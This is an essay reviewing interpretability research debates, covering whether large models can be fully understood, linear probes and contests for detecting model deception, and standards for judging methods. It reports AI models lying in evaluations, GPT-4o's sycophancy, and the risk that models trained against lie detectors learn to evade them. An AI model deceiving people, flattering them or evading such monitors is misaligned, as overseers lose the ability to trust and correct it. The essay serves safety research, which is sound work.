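### Is full understanding of a large model possible?

Gao is willing to bet on it, but Google DeepMind's team and the commenter who challenged him are not.

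In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to people who consider the project hopeless. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep working but a weaker reason to expect a complete account, since biologists don't have one of any animal. His description of networks also needs qualifying, because engineers built the training process rather than the solution it found, and deployed models usually generate text partly at random.

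Interpretability methods tend to gain reach by giving up precision. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) arranges common methods along a scale. At one end, each part of the explanation has to match a part of the original model. At the other, researchers can redescribe the model in more natural units, but they can no longer trace those units back to the original. Gao accepts a similar trade-off in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He writes that Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on the most capable models, while his own work on sparse models gives up that reach for more rigour.

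A commenter under Gao's essay proposed fully explaining models with one layer, then two, then four. This would provide better evidence than more failures, which won't settle the dispute because an optimist can always blame the tools. If the work roughly doubled at each step, fully explaining a large model would take a lot of work but be conceivable. If the work grew exponentially, as it did in ARC's case-by-case analysis, Gao's critics would have a strong argument. ARC's model with 432 parameters already provides an early test, but both sides would first have to agree on what counts as a full explanation.

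### Does safety need it?

Barez and colleagues recommend ambitious work to anyone whose long-term goal is to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. In their comparison of the six orientations, they rate ambitious work high on robustness to deception and pragmatic work medium. These ratings are judgements about what each approach could achieve. Nobody has a full mechanistic account of a deceptive model to test.

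FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that testing can't cover everything, because testers who wanted high confidence would have to check every high-risk situation they were worried about. FAR.AI wants better lie detectors, and it regards restrictions on what a model can do as a last layer of defence. It doesn't conclude that researchers need to understand the whole model. Someone can therefore believe that safety requires access to a model's internals and still reject the ambitious programme of understanding all of them.

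Potts does not fully support either side. He is enthusiastic about interpretability but admits that he has no clear safety success to point to. His example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of circuits or activations to find or fix it. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would spend heavily on adversarial testing. He would also make a long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

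Since he wrote that, Anthropic has steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its safety evaluation, and Google has put probes into Gemini. These cases weaken the complaint that interpretability has no practical role in safety, but they don't support the ambitious argument much, because both companies relied on simple directions and neither had to explain its model.

The case for the ambitious side would be convincing if a model passed both behavioural tests and simple probes, but a mechanistic account predicted a specific failure that was later observed. Gao's bracket circuit did something similar on a tiny scale by predicting mistakes on long lists. Blind audits could provide evidence for the other side. If teams using methods that need few resources kept finding planted flaws, including flaws designed to defeat those methods, it would be harder to argue that safety depends on full understanding.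 The argument would still be possible, since an audit with a planted flaw reveals little about flaws that nobody thought to plant.

### Will signals from activations last?

Much recent work relies on directions that separate honest from deceptive activity, and the results can look excellent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes a probe trained partly on the contrasting instructions that Zou and colleagues used. On realistic cases such as concealed insider trading, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

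Even so, the researchers did not consider the probe a robust defence. Part of the problem is false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so roughly ten out of eleven alarms are false. A forum post about the research, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, also suggests that the probe may partly detect the topic of deception, because it responded far more to text about deception than to ordinary chat.

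A contest in July 2026 compared white-box with black-box methods of lie detection. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false. It measured belief by whether the model answered consistently when it had no reason to lie. The suspect models had 27 to 120 billion parameters. Black-box detectors could question the suspect and consult a trusted judge model with 9 billion parameters. White-box detectors could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

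EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* (2026), by one of the leading teams, reports that the black-box approach went much further than the team had expected. Its black-box detector hid the suspect's answer, had the judge answer the question from its own knowledge, and then had the judge check the suspect's claims. It reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data. The team's white-box version reached 0.945, but what it added was mostly a step in which the suspect read its own conversation and was asked whether its reply had been honest. The detector measured how strongly the suspect favoured "no" over "yes". The team used an activation probe only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no claim the judge could check, so the small gain of 0.019 is weak evidence about the value of activations.

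The probes generalised badly. All five linear probes the team tested got at least one unfamiliar dataset backwards, ranking honest answers as more deceptive than lies. With the same set of questions, one of the contest's own baseline probes scored 0.854 on a Qwen model but 0.338 on a Gemma model, which is worse than chance.

The contest favored black-box methods, though, because most of its lies concerned facts that a judge could check. EleutherAI says it is unclear how well a weaker judge would work when a model deceives through how it weighs evidence or what it leaves out. FAR.AI argues more generally that a black-box monitor has to be capable enough to supervise the model and can't see information the model has but doesn't express. In principle, a probe can use the model's own knowledge, and would have more to use as that knowledge grew. FAR.AI also reports early signs that white-box signals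 hold up under adversarial pressure.

Using a lie detector to train a model is a harder test of the detector than changing the dataset. Anthropic says developers could potentially train a model to be more honest this way if the detector is robust enough. If it isn't, the model may learn to evade it instead. UK AISI lists this as an open problem, along with whether detectors that work on weaker models also work on stronger ones. It also asks whether a detector has found what the model believes or only what the model thinks its user believes.

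The most direct evidence would come from following one detector through a series of increasingly capable models, and from testing models after training, using a measure of honesty that played no part in the training. Both require reliable examples of lies. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector*, argue that researchers need clear cases of both honesty and strategic deception by models, and that the main difficulty is designing evaluations that supply them. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, usefully propose scoring a probe by how much it adds to a monitor that can already read the transcript.

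UK AISI raises the possibility that a model has to use some particular internal mechanism whenever it deceives anyone. A detector aimed at that mechanism could stay reliable as models improved, but researchers would have to understand the mechanism well enough to know that the model couldn't deceive without it. That would change the dispute, because researchers who want dependable probes may need the work of those who study circuits.

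### Tasks or faithfulness?

Google DeepMind judges its work by proxy tasks, and Schmidt Sciences, which offers between $300,000 and $1 million per project, has written a similar standard into its funding. It excludes research on better training objectives for SAEs unless the researchers test the effect on monitoring or steering, and work on predicting how models generalise unless it also bears on deception. Gao's circuits for Python brackets would presumably not qualify. Schmidt Sciences still wants steering methods that draw on an analysis of the model's reasoning, and it also welcomes results showing that simpler methods work better. But methods that use a model's internals take more work and still have to outperform a good prompt.

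Task success and faithfulness scores each have a known weakness as standards for judging interpretability methods. A method can succeed at a task for the wrong reason, as Makelov and colleagues' edit did, and faithfulness scores can improve without anyone learning what the explanations are useful for.

Geiger objects that many researchers avoid being held to either standard. He wants them to state in advance what would count as success and to accept failure if they miss it. He also criticises SAEs, partly on grounds of faithfulness. An SAE learns only from naturally occurring activations, never from the effects of changing them, and he thinks this is a poor basis for causal claims. *Call for Papers* (2026) from BlackboxNLP, a long-running workshop on interpreting language models, introduces a special track on a more basic requirement, that interpretability results be reproducible and reliable.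 This matters whichever standard a researcher prefers.

Researchers should be able to test whether the two standards conflict. They could collect many explanations of the same behaviour, score each one for faithfulness, and ask people to use them to predict where the model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the more faithful explanations led to better predictions, funders would have a reason to support work on faithfulness before it had any application. Otherwise, the ambitious side would need a different measure of progress. Drori's doubts about the sparse circuits are a reason to include explanations that fail the stricter tests as well as ones that pass.
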